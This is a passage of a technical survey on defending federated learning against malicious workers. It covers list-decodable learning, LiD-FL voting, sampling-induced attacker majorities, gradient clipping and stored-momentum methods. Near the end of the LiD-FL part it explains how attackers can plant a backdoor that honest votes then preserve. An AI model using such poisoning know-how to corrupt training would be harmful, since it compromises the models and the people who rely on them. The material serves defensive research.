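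The clean gradient is hard to keep secret over many rounds, even if nobody leaks the data. The server sends out the new model after each round, so workers can infer the combined gradient $F$ from the change. Attackers who also know every update can largely reconstruct $P$ and $\bar u$, and therefore the part of $u_0$ that the server used. With small steps, the clean gradient hardly changes between rounds, so this gives them a good estimate of its next value.

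The convergence proof in the 2023 version has a related gap. It assumes that the clean examples used to compute the clean gradient are independent of the current model. This is true in the first round, but afterward the model depends on those examples. A server could solve both problems by drawing new clean examples every round. At 50 per round, though, 1,000 rounds would require 50,000 clean examples, as many as all the workers in the regression experiment had combined.

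## Keeping several models when one answer cannot be guaranteed

The impossibility proof assumes that the server must return a single answer. In the ten-worker example, the pair −1 and +1 contains a good answer whichever side is honest. In *list-decodable learning*, the server therefore returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. The server needs no clean data to make the list, but someone still has to choose from it.

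The name comes from error-correcting codes, where a receiver that can't fully recover a damaged message may still narrow it down to a few possibilities. Balcan, Blum and Vempala brought the idea into machine learning in 2008 for a clustering problem. Charikar and colleagues then applied it to estimation in many dimensions in the paper that introduced semi-verified estimation.

### How long the list must be

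Suppose three of ten workers are honest and send updates near −1. Of the seven attackers, three send updates near +1, three send updates near +4, and one sends 9. If the server knows only that three workers are honest and that honest workers roughly agree, any of the three groups could be the honest one. The list −1, +1, +4 contains the right answer, and a shorter list might miss it. The attacker at 9 can't add a fourth possibility, because a believable group needs three members.

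In general, a believable group needs $\alpha n$ members, so the workers can form at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) uses the same construction to show that the list must grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the data consist of $1/\alpha$ equally large groups that are far apart, each group's centre is a valid answer, so the list needs an entry near each one.

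Noisy groups can overlap, so it is less obvious that a short list is enough. Chen and colleagues give a simple version of the argument for normally distributed noise. It starts with $l$ candidate means, each of which could be the true mean of an $\alpha$ share of the data. If the candidates are far enough apart, at least half of each one's data lie closer to it than to any other candidate. Each candidate then has a share of at least $\alpha/2$ to itself. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so $l$ is at most $2/\alpha$, which means at most six candidates for $\alpha = 0.3$.

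This also gives a way to build the list. The server repeatedly adds a plausible mean that is far from every existing entry, and stops when none are left. The true mean is plausible, so it must lie near some entry. The search would take far too long in many dimensions, but it proves that a short list exists.

### How accurate the best entry can be

Charikar and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can produce such a list. They assume that honest data have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. With at least $d/\alpha$ data points in $d$ dimensions, their list has a length proportional to $1/\alpha$ and contains an entry whose distance from the true mean is at most a constant times

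$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}} .$$

The number of dimensions affects how much data the algorithm needs, but not the error. A somewhat longer list allows a smaller error. For $\alpha = 0.3$, the error bound is about 1.7 times smaller for a list of six than for a list of three.

Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that this result is nearly the best possible. If we know only the variance of the honest data, an error proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ is unavoidable for any list whose length depends only on $\alpha$. Attackers can move the average that far without making the variance look unusual, as in the relation between bias and variance in the previous section.

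The error can be smaller when the honest data are known to be normally distributed, because averaging higher powers of distance reveals small groups of distant points. Suppose 1% of the points lie ten standard deviations from the rest. They add only 1 to the average squared distance, which is easy to hide, but they add 100 to the average fourth power, which would be about 3 for normal noise alone. The best achievable error for normal data is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}$. Ignoring constants, this is 2.1 standard deviations at $\alpha = 0.01$, compared with 10 when only the variance is known. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the difference is small, 1.1 compared with 1.8. Getting close to the lower error requires computation that grows quickly with the power used, and Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that a much faster algorithm is unlikely to exist.

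Their algorithm also avoids a problem with the filter in the previous section, which could remove the honest workers if it ran too long. The algorithm splits the data into several possibly overlapping subsets and continues with each one separately. At least one subset keeps nearly all the honest points and fewer of the false ones.

A short list can't do better than these errors, but a longer one can. For normal data, Chen and colleagues proved that an error of $\varepsilon$ standard deviations requires a list of length

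$$\exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant. With that constant set to 1 and $\alpha = 0.3$, an error of 0.5 takes about 330 entries and an error of 0.1 takes about $10^{63}$. The list gets so long because plausible means that lie close together can share most of their data, so the attackers can create many more of them.

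### From one estimate to a whole training run

These results concern a single estimate, but federated learning needs a new one every round. If the server keeps three candidate updates per round and continues training from each of them, it has 59,049 models after ten rounds.

Another option is to train separate models with small random teams. If a fraction $\alpha$ of workers are honest, a small team of $k$ workers is entirely honest with probability about $\alpha^k$, so drawing one such team takes about $(1/\alpha)^k$ attempts on average. (Charikar and colleagues make the same argument about random sets of data points.) With 40% honest workers, this is about 16 attempts for teams of three. But if 14 of 35 workers are honest, drawing a team of all 14 honest workers takes about 2.3 billion attempts on average.

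The server therefore has to discard models along the way. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) lets the workers decide which ones by voting. The server keeps a list of $q$ models, and each round goes as follows.

1. The server picks one model from the list and one worker, both at random, and sends the model to the worker.
2. The worker trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A malicious worker can return anything.
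3. The server applies the update to a copy of the model and adds this copy to the list, which now has $q+1$ models.
4. All workers receive the list. Each honest worker measures the loss of every model on data it has set aside for this purpose, and votes for the model with the lowest loss. Malicious workers vote as they like.
5. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The server keeps the old model alongside the new one, so a malicious update adds a bad candidate without changing the good model. To remove the good model, the attackers then have to get it voted out.

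Unlike the method in the previous section, LiD-FL also doesn't need more workers for larger models. This is because it compares finished models by their losses, which are single numbers, instead of estimating an average update.

### Why a malicious majority can't vote out the best model

Suppose 14 of 35 workers are honest and the server keeps two models, so each vote is among three models and the one with the fewest votes is removed. All the honest workers vote for model A. To get A removed, the attackers must give each of the other two models at least 14 votes (a tie might be enough), which takes 28 votes, but they have only 21. If they split these 11 to 10, the model with 10 votes is removed and A stays.

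With a list of one, each vote would be between two models, and the attackers' 21 votes would beat A's 14.

For the general rule, suppose all $\alpha n$ honest workers vote for the same model. The attackers can get it removed only if each of the $q$ other models also has at least $\alpha n$ votes, which takes at least $(q+1)\alpha n$ votes in total. Each of the $n$ workers has one vote, so this is impossible if $(q+1)\alpha > 1$. The smallest list that meets this condition has $q = \lfloor 1/\alpha\rfloor$ models, which is also the number of separate groups that attackers can imitate.

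The honest workers don't have to be unanimous. A model is safe if it has more than $n/(q+1)$ votes, which means at least 12 votes in the example, so two of the 14 honest workers can make a mistake. If three do, A has 11 votes and the other models can have 12 each.

The server needs a lower bound on $\alpha$ to choose $q$. If it keeps two models because it expects at least 14 honest workers but there are only 11, the 24 attackers can remove any model the honest workers prefer. When honest workers are a majority, a list of one is enough, and the vote decides between the old model and the new one.

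### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that one model on the list approaches the best possible model under these conditions:

- All workers' data come from the same distribution, and honest workers have equal amounts.
- The loss is strongly convex and smooth, with a curvature between $\mu > 0$ and $M$. Each chosen worker takes one training step of size $1/M$, and the noise in its gradient has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
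- The list has at least $\lfloor 1/\alpha\rfloor$ models.
- Whenever an honest worker measures a model's loss, the result is within $\eta$ of the true value with probability at least $p$, independently of the other workers.
- There are enough workers to keep the probability of a failed vote below $\delta$ in each round. A vote fails if the best model is better than all the others by at least $2\eta$ and is removed anyway.

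Let $L$ be the average loss of the honest workers and $x^*$ the model that minimises it. With probability at least $1-\delta T$, after $T$ rounds the list contains a model $x_T$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x_T)-L(x^*)] \;\le\; e^{-\frac{\mu\alpha}{Mq}T}\,\big(L(x_0)-L(x^*)\big) + \frac{q\,(4M\eta+\sigma^2)}{2\mu\alpha} .$$

(The formula leaves out some factors of $1-\delta$, which are very close to 1.)

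The fraction $\alpha/q$ is the probability that the server picks both the best model and an honest worker. This happens in one round out of five with 40% honest workers and a list of two, and in one round out of 25 with 20% honest workers and a list of five. Progress is therefore much slower than in ordinary training, and every round uses only one worker's data.

The last term is the error that remains however long training goes on. Its $\sigma^2$ part is larger than necessary, because gradient noise affects the best model only in the rounds that train it. Counting the noise only in those rounds removes the factor $q/\alpha$ from this part.

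The $\eta$ part reflects a real weakness. An attacker can submit a copy of the best model, altered so that its loss is slightly less than $2\eta$ higher. The honest workers can't reliably tell the two apart, so their votes may split, and the attackers can then remove the better one. By repeating this, they can raise the loss by up to $2\eta$ at a time. Good rounds lower it again, but if $M$ is ten times $\mu$, with 40% honest workers and a list of two, the bound allows an excess loss of $100\eta$.

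Measuring losses that precisely takes a lot of data. For losses between 0 and $H$, Liu and colleagues give a number of examples that is enough:

$$\frac{2H^2\ln\frac{2}{1-p}}{\eta^2} .$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.01H$, that is about 74,000 examples per worker. The workers in the handwriting experiments had on average about 200 each for this purpose, which gives $\eta = 0.19H$. The remaining error in the bound would be $19H$, far above the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this sample size. Actual votes should be more reliable than the bound implies, because each worker tests all models on the same examples and much of the error cancels in the comparison.

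### How reliable each vote has to be, and a missing square

An honest worker is certain to vote correctly if all $q+1$ of its measurements are accurate, which has probability $p^{q+1}$ if they are independent. On average, the best model then gets at least $p^{q+1}\alpha n$ votes, and this has to be more than $n/(q+1)$. The condition is therefore

$$p^{q+1} > \frac{1}{(q+1)\alpha} .$$

For $\alpha = 0.4$ and a list of two, $p^3$ must exceed 0.833, so $p$ must exceed 0.941. The requirement is stricter when $1/\alpha$ is just below a whole number. With 34% honest workers and a list of two, $p$ must exceed 0.993. A list of three lowers the threshold to 0.926 but makes good rounds less frequent.

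The average number of votes isn't enough for a guarantee, because chance can make several honest workers go wrong in the same round. Liu and colleagues bound this probability with Hoeffding's inequality. If $k = \alpha n$ is the number of honest workers and

$$\Delta = p^{q+1} - \frac{1}{(q+1)\alpha},$$

the inequality gives a failure probability of at most $e^{-2k\Delta^2}$. The proof starts with the correct expression, but the next line has $e^{-2k\Delta}$, without the square. Since $\Delta$ is less than 1, this makes failures seem less likely than the inequality allows. The number of workers in the theorem inherits the mistake:

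$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha\Delta} \quad\text{(as printed)},\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha\Delta^2} \quad\text{(with the square)}.$$

For example, suppose 40% of workers are honest, the list size is two, $p = 0.99$, and the acceptable chance of at least one failed vote in 1,500 rounds is 5%. The printed formula then requires about 95 workers, and the corrected one requires about 690.

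Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound, so 690 workers are more than necessary. If every inaccurate measurement leads to a wrong vote, an exact calculation gives about 125. With 95 workers, the chance of at least one failed vote is about 16% instead of 5%. The printed formula is therefore wrong, but by much less than the corrected one implies, and the rest of the proof still works with the larger number. With 35 workers, as in the experiments, the same calculation gives a failure probability of 0.7% per round, or about 11 failures in 1,500 rounds. This is a worst case that assumes a clear best model in every round and attackers who always split their votes perfectly.

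### When honest workers want different models

The vote, like the proof, depends on all workers' data coming from the same distribution. Suppose seven of the 14 honest workers are children's hospitals and the other seven treat adults, and each group prefers a different model. Each model then gets only seven of the 12 votes it needs, so the 21 attackers can remove whichever one they choose.

A longer list, of five models, would protect both favourites, because each group of seven makes up 20% of the workers. But the server would have to set the length by the smallest honest group it wants to protect, not the total honest share, and training would slow as the list grew. Liu and colleagues leave differing data to future work.

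### Experiments with 35 workers

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and on CIFAR-10. They divided the images randomly among 35 workers, so the workers had similar data. On FEMNIST, they trained a logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and a small image network, each with 40%, 60% and 80% attackers. On CIFAR-10, they tested only 60% attackers. The list always had the minimum length, which is one model for 40% attackers, two for 60% and five for 80%.

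The attackers used six methods, including wrong labels, reversed updates, small changes within the normal spread of honest workers' updates, and random noise. The table compares LiD-FL with norm bounding, which limits the length of each update before averaging. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Attackers | Data and model | LiD-FL, worst | Norm bounding, worst | LiD-FL, noise | Norm bounding, noise |
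|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | FEMNIST, regression | 57% | 24% | 57% | 63% |
| 40% | FEMNIST, network | 74% | 5% | 74% | 80% |
| 60% | FEMNIST, regression | 55% | 1% | 55% | 61% |
| 60% | FEMNIST, network | 71% | 0% | 71% | 78% |
| 60% | CIFAR-10, network | 50% | 9% | 51% | 63% |
| 80% | FEMNIST, regression | 49% | 1% | 49% | 57% |
| 80% | FEMNIST, network | 58% | 0% | 71% | 60% |

LiD-FL was far better in the worst case, and its accuracy on the regression fell only slightly as the share of attackers rose. But under random noise, norm bounding did better in every test except the last. On CIFAR-10, even the plain average reached 57% under noise, compared with 51% for LiD-FL. Random vectors largely cancel in an average. The average also benefits from all the honest workers' updates, while LiD-FL uses one worker at a time.

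The last row is doubtful. For the network on FEMNIST, the average and the two kinds of median have the same published results at 80% attackers as at 60%, including the standard deviations. Four of LiD-FL's six results are also identical. Some of these figures were probably copied by mistake, so the regression is better evidence for the effect of 80% attackers.

The 58% in that row comes from the attack with small changes and has a standard deviation of 26 points over five runs. Four runs near 71% and one near 6% would produce these figures, so one run may have collapsed. Of the six attacks, this one is closest to the weakness in the theorem, because it produces models that are hard to tell from honest ones.

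### The voting attacks

The malicious workers also cast hostile votes, and in most experiments they all voted for the model with the highest loss. This keeps a bad model on the list and wastes rounds on it, but it can't remove the honest workers' favourite from a list of two or more. Only the bad model can get more votes than the favourite, because every other model gets only honest votes.

In a second version, each attacker voted at random for any model except the best one. This comes closer to the even split that does the most damage. With 60% attackers, random voting made little difference in most cases, but it reduced the network's accuracy from 72% to 60% under the attack with small changes. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who coordinate an even split or wait until the honest votes are divided.

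Most of the false updates were also designed for other defences. One attack multiplies the honest average by −0.73 at this share of attackers, just enough to reverse the average of all updates. Against LiD-FL, it only produces a clearly worse model, which honest workers can easily recognise.

With 60% attackers, accuracy stayed about the same as the list grew from two to five models, while the variation between runs mostly shrank.

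Liu and colleagues also tried using more than one worker per round. All 35 workers train the chosen model. The server then picks one update at random and averages it with its nearest neighbours, forming a group as large as the number of honest workers. It removes that group, repeats the process with the remaining updates, and then picks one of the averages at random. With 60% attackers, this raised the network's accuracy under noise from 71% to 77%, almost level with norm bounding, and its lowest accuracy under any attack from 71% to 74%. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

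### Who picks the final model

The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each final list. The experimenters found that model by testing all the models on all the workers' test data. A real user has to choose a model without knowing which workers are honest.

An honest worker can choose among the models by testing them on its own data. In the FEMNIST experiments, each worker had about 115 test images on average, easily enough to distinguish a model with 72% accuracy from one with 5%. The worker might confuse models with 72% and 70% accuracy, but choosing the worse one would lower its accuracy by only two percentage points.

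But a worker with enough data to choose a model could also train one by itself. Each worker had about 830 training images on average, or 13 per class, while 14 honest workers together had about 11,600. A model trained on all of their images should be better, but the experiments don't include models trained by single workers, so they don't show how much better.

A server without data can't reliably choose a good model from the list. It can't rely on the votes, because attackers with 21 of 35 votes can make their model the most popular. It also can't rely on combining the models' predictions, because only one model on the list is guaranteed to be good and the others can outvote it. If the server picks at random from a list of two, it gets a good model half of the time in the worst case, which is no better than the coin toss in the impossibility argument. A new user who has no data and doesn't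 know whom to trust has the same problem.

With ten clean labelled images, the server could almost always tell a model with 72% accuracy from one with 5%. It would need the images only once, after training, so they could stay secret until then and attackers couldn't adapt to them.

Neither the votes nor the final choice protects against backdoors. When the server picks a malicious worker, that worker can train the model properly and add a backdoor at the same time. The new model then has a lower loss on ordinary data, so honest workers vote for it, and the attackers can vote out the clean version. After a few such rounds, every model on the list may contain the backdoor. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only a low loss on the honest workers' data.

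## Rounds in which sampling gives attackers a temporary majority

The impossibility proof assumes that attackers make up the same share of participants in every round. In a large system their share varies, because the server requests updates from only a small random sample of workers each round. Even if most workers are honest, attackers will make up most of the sample in some rounds.

Suppose 30% of a large population is malicious and the server samples ten workers per round. Attackers then hold at least six of the ten places in 4.7% of rounds. They hold exactly five in another 10.3%, and the impossibility argument also applies when attackers hold half the places.

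If the server draws $k$ different workers from $n$, of whom $f$ are malicious, the probability of drawing exactly $i$ attackers is

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{n-f}{k-i}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

Summing this over every $i \ge k/2$ gives the probability that attackers fill at least half the places. In a population of only 100 with 30 attackers, they get six or more of ten places in 3.9% of rounds. This is slightly below 4.7% because each attacker drawn leaves fewer attackers to fill the remaining places.

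The risk also accumulates over rounds. If a bad round has probability $P$ and rounds are independent, the chance of at least one bad round in $T$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^T$ (Maric and Abbas, 2026, *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*). The table is for a large population with 30% attackers.

| Workers sampled | Attackers hold more than half | Attackers hold half or more | At least one round with half or more, in 1,000 |
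|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 15.0% | almost certain |
| 20 | 1.7% | 4.8% | almost certain |
| 50 | 0.09% | 0.24% | 91% |
| 100 | 0.0009% | 0.0022% | 2.2% |

A slightly larger sample can be riskier. Attackers make up at least half of a nine-worker sample in 9.9% of rounds, but at least half of a ten-worker sample in 15.0%, because ten workers can split evenly. Some rules also fail before attackers reach half. Krum's original condition allows at most three attackers among ten workers, and a random sample exceeds that limit in 35% of rounds.

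### How many workers to sample

The simplest protection is a sample large enough that a bad round probably never happens. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large. Let $q = f/n$ be the malicious share and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable chance of even one bad round in $T$. It is enough to sample

$$k \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)} .$$

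For 1,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, this gives:

| Malicious share | Workers to sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 40% | 634 |
| 45% | 2,569 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population, so 150 workers are enough whether there are a thousand or a billion. When 30% of workers are attackers, training for ten times as many rounds requires only about 26 more workers per round. The formula somewhat overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation for a large population gives 105. But Allouah and colleagues also prove that the sample can't be safely reduced by more than a constant factor.

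The server must also choose $f$, the number of attackers its aggregation rule allows for, and when the sample is small, it must set $f$ well above the average number of attackers per round. In one experiment, 15 of 150 workers were malicious, and the server sampled 26 workers in each of 500 rounds. Such a sample contains 2.6 attackers on average, but the rule had to allow for 11 to be safe in every round. Setting $f$ higher than the actual number of attackers weakens the rule's guarantee.

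A larger sample brings the two numbers closer together, but with diminishing returns. With 30% attackers, sampling more than about 325 workers no longer improves the order of the remaining error. Without attackers, a larger sample would keep reducing the leading term in the error.

Allouah and colleagues also tested for this threshold experimentally, on FEMNIST with 30 attackers among 150 workers. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers per round. Their formula gives a guaranteed threshold of 57 for this setup, about twice the observed one.

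This approach needs enough workers to be available at once. Maric and Abbas consider networks that include satellites, where a worker may be in contact only briefly. They recommend that the server skip a round or wait for more updates when too few arrive.

### What one bad round can do

With a standard rule such as the median, attackers who hold a majority of the sample can set the combined update for that round to any size. In the earlier one-parameter example with the loss $x^2/2$ and step size 0.1, honest workers send 1.8 when the model is at 1.8. If most of the sampled workers send 1,000,000 instead, the next step takes the model to about −100,000.

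Each honest round then reduces the distance to the minimum by 10%, so the model needs about 100 honest rounds to get back to where it was. But if attackers get a majority in 4.7% of rounds, the next bad round comes after about 21 rounds on average, and the model never recovers. A neural network might not recover even if there were no more bad rounds.

Maric and Abbas point out that a round with an attacker majority does less harm if the attack is weak. However, attackers can save their strongest attack for such a round.

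### Clipping the differences between gradients

To *clip* a vector $v$ at length $\lambda$ means to shorten it to that length if it is longer:

$$\mathrm{clip}_\lambda(v) = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\lambda}{\lVert v\rVert}\Big)\, v .$$

Clipping updates at a fixed length would prevent the jump to −100,000, but attackers could keep sending vectors of the full permitted length while honest gradients get shorter as the model improves. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) therefore clip the *change* in each worker's gradient from one model to the next. If the curvature of the loss is at most $M$, an honest gradient changes by at most $M\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert$, so the server can calculate how large an honest change can be.

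The server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the gradient. Without the optional compression of messages, each round goes as follows.

1. The server moves the model to $x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma g_t$.
2. It decides at random whether this will be an ordinary round or, with a small probability $p$, a large one.
3. In an ordinary round, it samples $k$ workers. Each computes its gradient at $x_{t+1}$ and at $x_t$ on the same small batch of data and sends the difference $\Delta_i$. The server clips the differences, combines them with a robust rule $F$ and adds the result to its estimate:
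$$g_{t+1} = g_t + F\big(\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}(\Delta_1),\dots,\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}(\Delta_k)\big), \qquad \lambda = 2M\lVert x_{t+1}-x_t\rVert .$$
4. In a large round, it samples many more workers. Each sends the gradient over its entire dataset, and the server replaces $g_{t+1}$ with the robust combination of these gradients, without clipping.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the model was at 2 with the correct estimate $g_t = 2$, and has moved to 1.8. Honest workers send a difference of −0.2, so the new estimate is 1.8. The clipping level is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. If attackers hold the majority and send 1,000,000, the server clips this to 0.4, and the estimate becomes 2.4. The next step takes the model to 1.56 instead of 1.62.

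Since $x_{t+1}-x_t = -\gamma g_t$, a bad ordinary round can lengthen the estimate by a factor of at most $1 + 2M\gamma$, or 1.2 here, provided that the rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input. This bound is the same whether attackers hold six of the ten places or all ten.

Ordinary rounds don't repair the damage. If the workers in the next round are honest, they correctly report that the true gradient fell from 1.8 to 1.56. The estimate falls by the same amount, from 2.4 to 2.16, so the error is still 0.6. The server needs the large rounds to remove such errors.

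### The theorem and its conditions

Malinovsky and colleagues prove that the method works even if the server samples a single worker in ordinary rounds. The conditions are:

- Attackers are less than half of the whole population.
- Honest workers' losses are smooth, and their gradients differ from the average by a mean square of at most $G^2$.
- The robust rule tolerates a share $\delta < 1/2$ of attackers, and its output is at most a fixed multiple of its longest input.
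- Large rounds include at least $f/\delta$ workers, so that attackers stay within the tolerated share even if the server happens to draw all of them.

With 30 attackers among 100 workers and a rule that tolerates 40% attackers, a large round needs 75 workers. In a population of a million with the same share of attackers, it would need 750,000. The requirement is this high because it rules out any chance that attackers exceed 40% of a large round. In practice, a random sample of a few hundred workers would be almost as safe.

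For a model $\hat x$ picked at random from those visited in $T$ rounds, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\hat x)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\Phi_0}{\gamma (T+1)} + \frac{4CG^2}{p},$$

where $\Phi_0$ measures how far training has to go and $C$ is roughly proportional to $\delta$. The first term disappears with more training. The second doesn't, unless all honest workers have similar enough data that $G$ is zero.

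Both terms get worse when large rounds are rare. To keep the average work per round low, Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a $p$ no larger than either the share of workers in an ordinary sample or the share of a worker's data in one batch. If workers hold 1,000 examples and use ten at a time, $p$ is at most 0.01, which multiplies the last term by at least 100. Allouah and colleagues criticise the method for this, since the best possible error doesn't contain the factor $1/p$.

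The permitted step size also shrinks in proportion to $p$. When the server samples ten of 100 workers, 30 of the 100 are attackers, $\delta = 0.4$ and $p = 0.1$, the theorem's formula requires steps at least 190 times shorter than the $1/M$ that ordinary gradient descent can use. The proof therefore shows that training converges, but at a speed that few people would accept.

Large rounds require a lot of computation from the workers too, because each has to process its entire dataset. The first author's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026), includes an analysis that doesn't require these full passes.

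### Experiments with clipping

Malinovsky and colleagues designed an attack for temporary majorities. The attackers follow the protocol until they outnumber the honest workers in a round, then push the model back towards its starting point. In the first test, 15 honest and five malicious workers trained a logistic regression, and the server sampled four at a time. Attackers get three or four of those places in 3.2% of ordinary rounds, which was enough to keep the model at its starting point when the server didn't clip. With clipping, the model converged to the exact solution and needed less total computation than when all 20 workers took part in every round.

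All workers had the same data in this test, which is the easiest case for the method. The experimenters also acknowledge that other attacks might hurt a server that clips more than one that doesn't. They therefore ran a second test on handwritten digits, with uneven data and four attacks. Because the original method tends to work poorly for neural networks, they used a simpler version, in which the server compares each worker's update $u_i$ with its own previous result:

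$$g_t = g_{t-1} + F\big(\mathrm{clip}_\lambda(u_1-g_{t-1}),\dots,\mathrm{clip}_\lambda(u_k-g_{t-1})\big).$$

Clipping did at least as well as no clipping, and only the versions with clipping withstood the attack that pushes the model back to its starting point. This version of the method has no proof, but unlike the original, it can correct an old error in any honest round, because workers send whole updates rather than only changes.

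### Keeping the last update from every worker

The server can also avoid a temporary majority by keeping information from earlier rounds. In *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025), the server stores a running average $m_i$ of each worker's gradients and applies the robust rule to all $n$ stored vectors in each round. If six of ten sampled workers are malicious but only 30 of all 100 workers are, the rule receives 30 malicious vectors and 70 honest ones, though most of the honest ones are out of date.

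When each worker takes part with probability $p$, the update is

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-ap)\,m_i + \begin{cases} a\,u_i & \text{if worker } i \text{ takes part,}\\ 0 & \text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

where $u_i$ is the worker's new gradient and $a$ sets how much it counts. Old vectors therefore fade gradually. If the gradient $u$ stayed constant, each stored vector would equal $u$ on average, but its variance would be

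$$\frac{a(1-p)}{2-ap}\,\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

With $a = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, that is nearly half of $\lVert u\rVert^2$, even if all honest workers have the same data, because some have just reported and others haven't for a while. Attackers can hide in this variation as they can in real differences between datasets.

This is probably why the convergence theorem tolerates so few attackers. It requires a malicious share below $1/(60c(B^2 + a(1-p)))$, where $c$ describes the quality of the robust rule and $B$ measures how much the data differ, as in the impossibility results. With Otsuka and colleagues' example value of $c = 10$, and with $B = 0$, $a = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the limit is 0.19%. They call the condition mild because the limit doesn't shrink to zero as participation falls.

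In their experiments, 5 of 25 workers (20%) were malicious, over 100 times that limit. Each worker took part with probability 10%, so attackers outnumbered honest workers in about 7% of rounds. On CIFAR-10, standard training with a robust rule collapsed during the first pass through the data. The simpler clipping method mostly avoided collapse but was less accurate, and it sometimes failed when workers had different data. Stored vectors gave the best accuracy in most settings, though they did poorly with some aggregation rules. None of the attacks was designed to exploit stored vectors.

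The method suits a few dozen organisations better than a billion phones. The server has to store one vector per worker, each as long as the model, and Allouah and colleagues note that in large systems a worker may be picked too rarely for its past gradients to be useful.

### When attackers take part more often

All of these calculations assume that attackers and honest workers are equally likely to take part. Attackers can keep their devices online all the time, or join only when few others do. If attackers take part with probability $p_B$ and honest workers with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected malicious share of a round as

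$$\frac{f p_B}{f p_B + (n-f)\,p_H} .$$

If 30% of workers are malicious and take part three times as often as the others, they make up 56% of a typical round, so they have a majority regularly rather than occasionally.

A larger sample doesn't help against a lasting majority. If 60% of the available workers are malicious, attackers make up at least half of the sample in 83% of rounds when the server samples ten workers, and in 98% when it samples 100. Clipping still limits what they can do in an ordinary round, but they also control the large rounds, where the server doesn't clip. Stored vectors also fail, because most of them come from attackers. The impossibility result applies in full to such a majority, and the proofs for all three approaches assume $f < n/2$.

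### Attackers whose identities change

Attackers can also remain a minority in every round while their identities change, for example when malware spreads to some devices and owners clean others. This is a problem for methods that rely on past updates, because when a worker becomes honest again, its running average still contains false gradients. After enough changes, most workers' averages may contain false gradients, even though most workers were honest in every round.

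Earlier research had shown that training can fail to converge if the attackers change in every round. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) prove that their method converges almost as fast when the attackers change in at most about $\sqrt T$ of $T$ rounds (100 of 10,000, for example) as the best methods do when the attackers are fixed. Beyond that, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the number of changes.

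The method uses a short memory. Workers need large batches of data to reduce the noise in which attackers can hide, but large batches in every round would be too expensive. The server therefore draws a random number $J$ that equals $j$ with probability $2^{-j}$. It obtains robust combinations $g^0$, $g^{J-1}$ and $g^J$ from batches of 1, $2^{J-1}$ and $2^J$ examples per worker, and uses

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\big(g^J - g^{J-1}\big).$$

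If $2^J$ exceeds $T$, the method uses $g^0$ alone. The factor $2^J$ cancels the probability $2^{-J}$, so on average the differences add up to the result for the largest permitted batch. For $T = 1{,}000$, that batch has 512 examples, but each worker processes only about 15 examples per round on average. The estimate is noisier than one from a full batch of 512, but it has the same average, so attackers can introduce much less lasting bias.

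A worker may turn malicious while it is computing a large batch, so Dorfman and colleagues add a filter that catches large errors. They assume that all workers draw from the same data, that the noise in honest gradients stays within a fixed limit, and that honest workers are a majority in every round. Because of the last assumption, the method doesn't protect against rounds in which sampling gives attackers a majority.

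### Honest majorities in training split into stages

When a model is too large for one machine, the operator can use *pipeline parallelism*, which divides the model's layers into stages. Several workers run copies of each stage and pass their intermediate results to the next stage. Attackers who are a minority overall could still, by chance, be a majority in one stage.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the results from each stage and flags workers that deviate from it too much. This requires an honest majority in every stage. Their lemma covers $S$ stages of $w$ workers each, with workers assigned at random. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every stage has an honest majority if the total number of attackers satisfies

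$$f \le S\left(\frac{w}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{w}{2}\ln\frac{S}{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality. A stage has $f/S$ attackers on average, and the probability that it has at least $s$ more than that is at most $e^{-2s^2/w}$. The probability that this happens in at least one of the $S$ stages is therefore at most $Se^{-2s^2/w}$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $s$ gives the square root in the formula.

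For four stages of 64 workers and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the square root is 13.8. The limit is therefore $4 \times (32 - 13.8)$, or 72 attackers. That is 28% of the 256 workers. An exact calculation gives a limit of 88 attackers, or 34%, for the same 1% risk.

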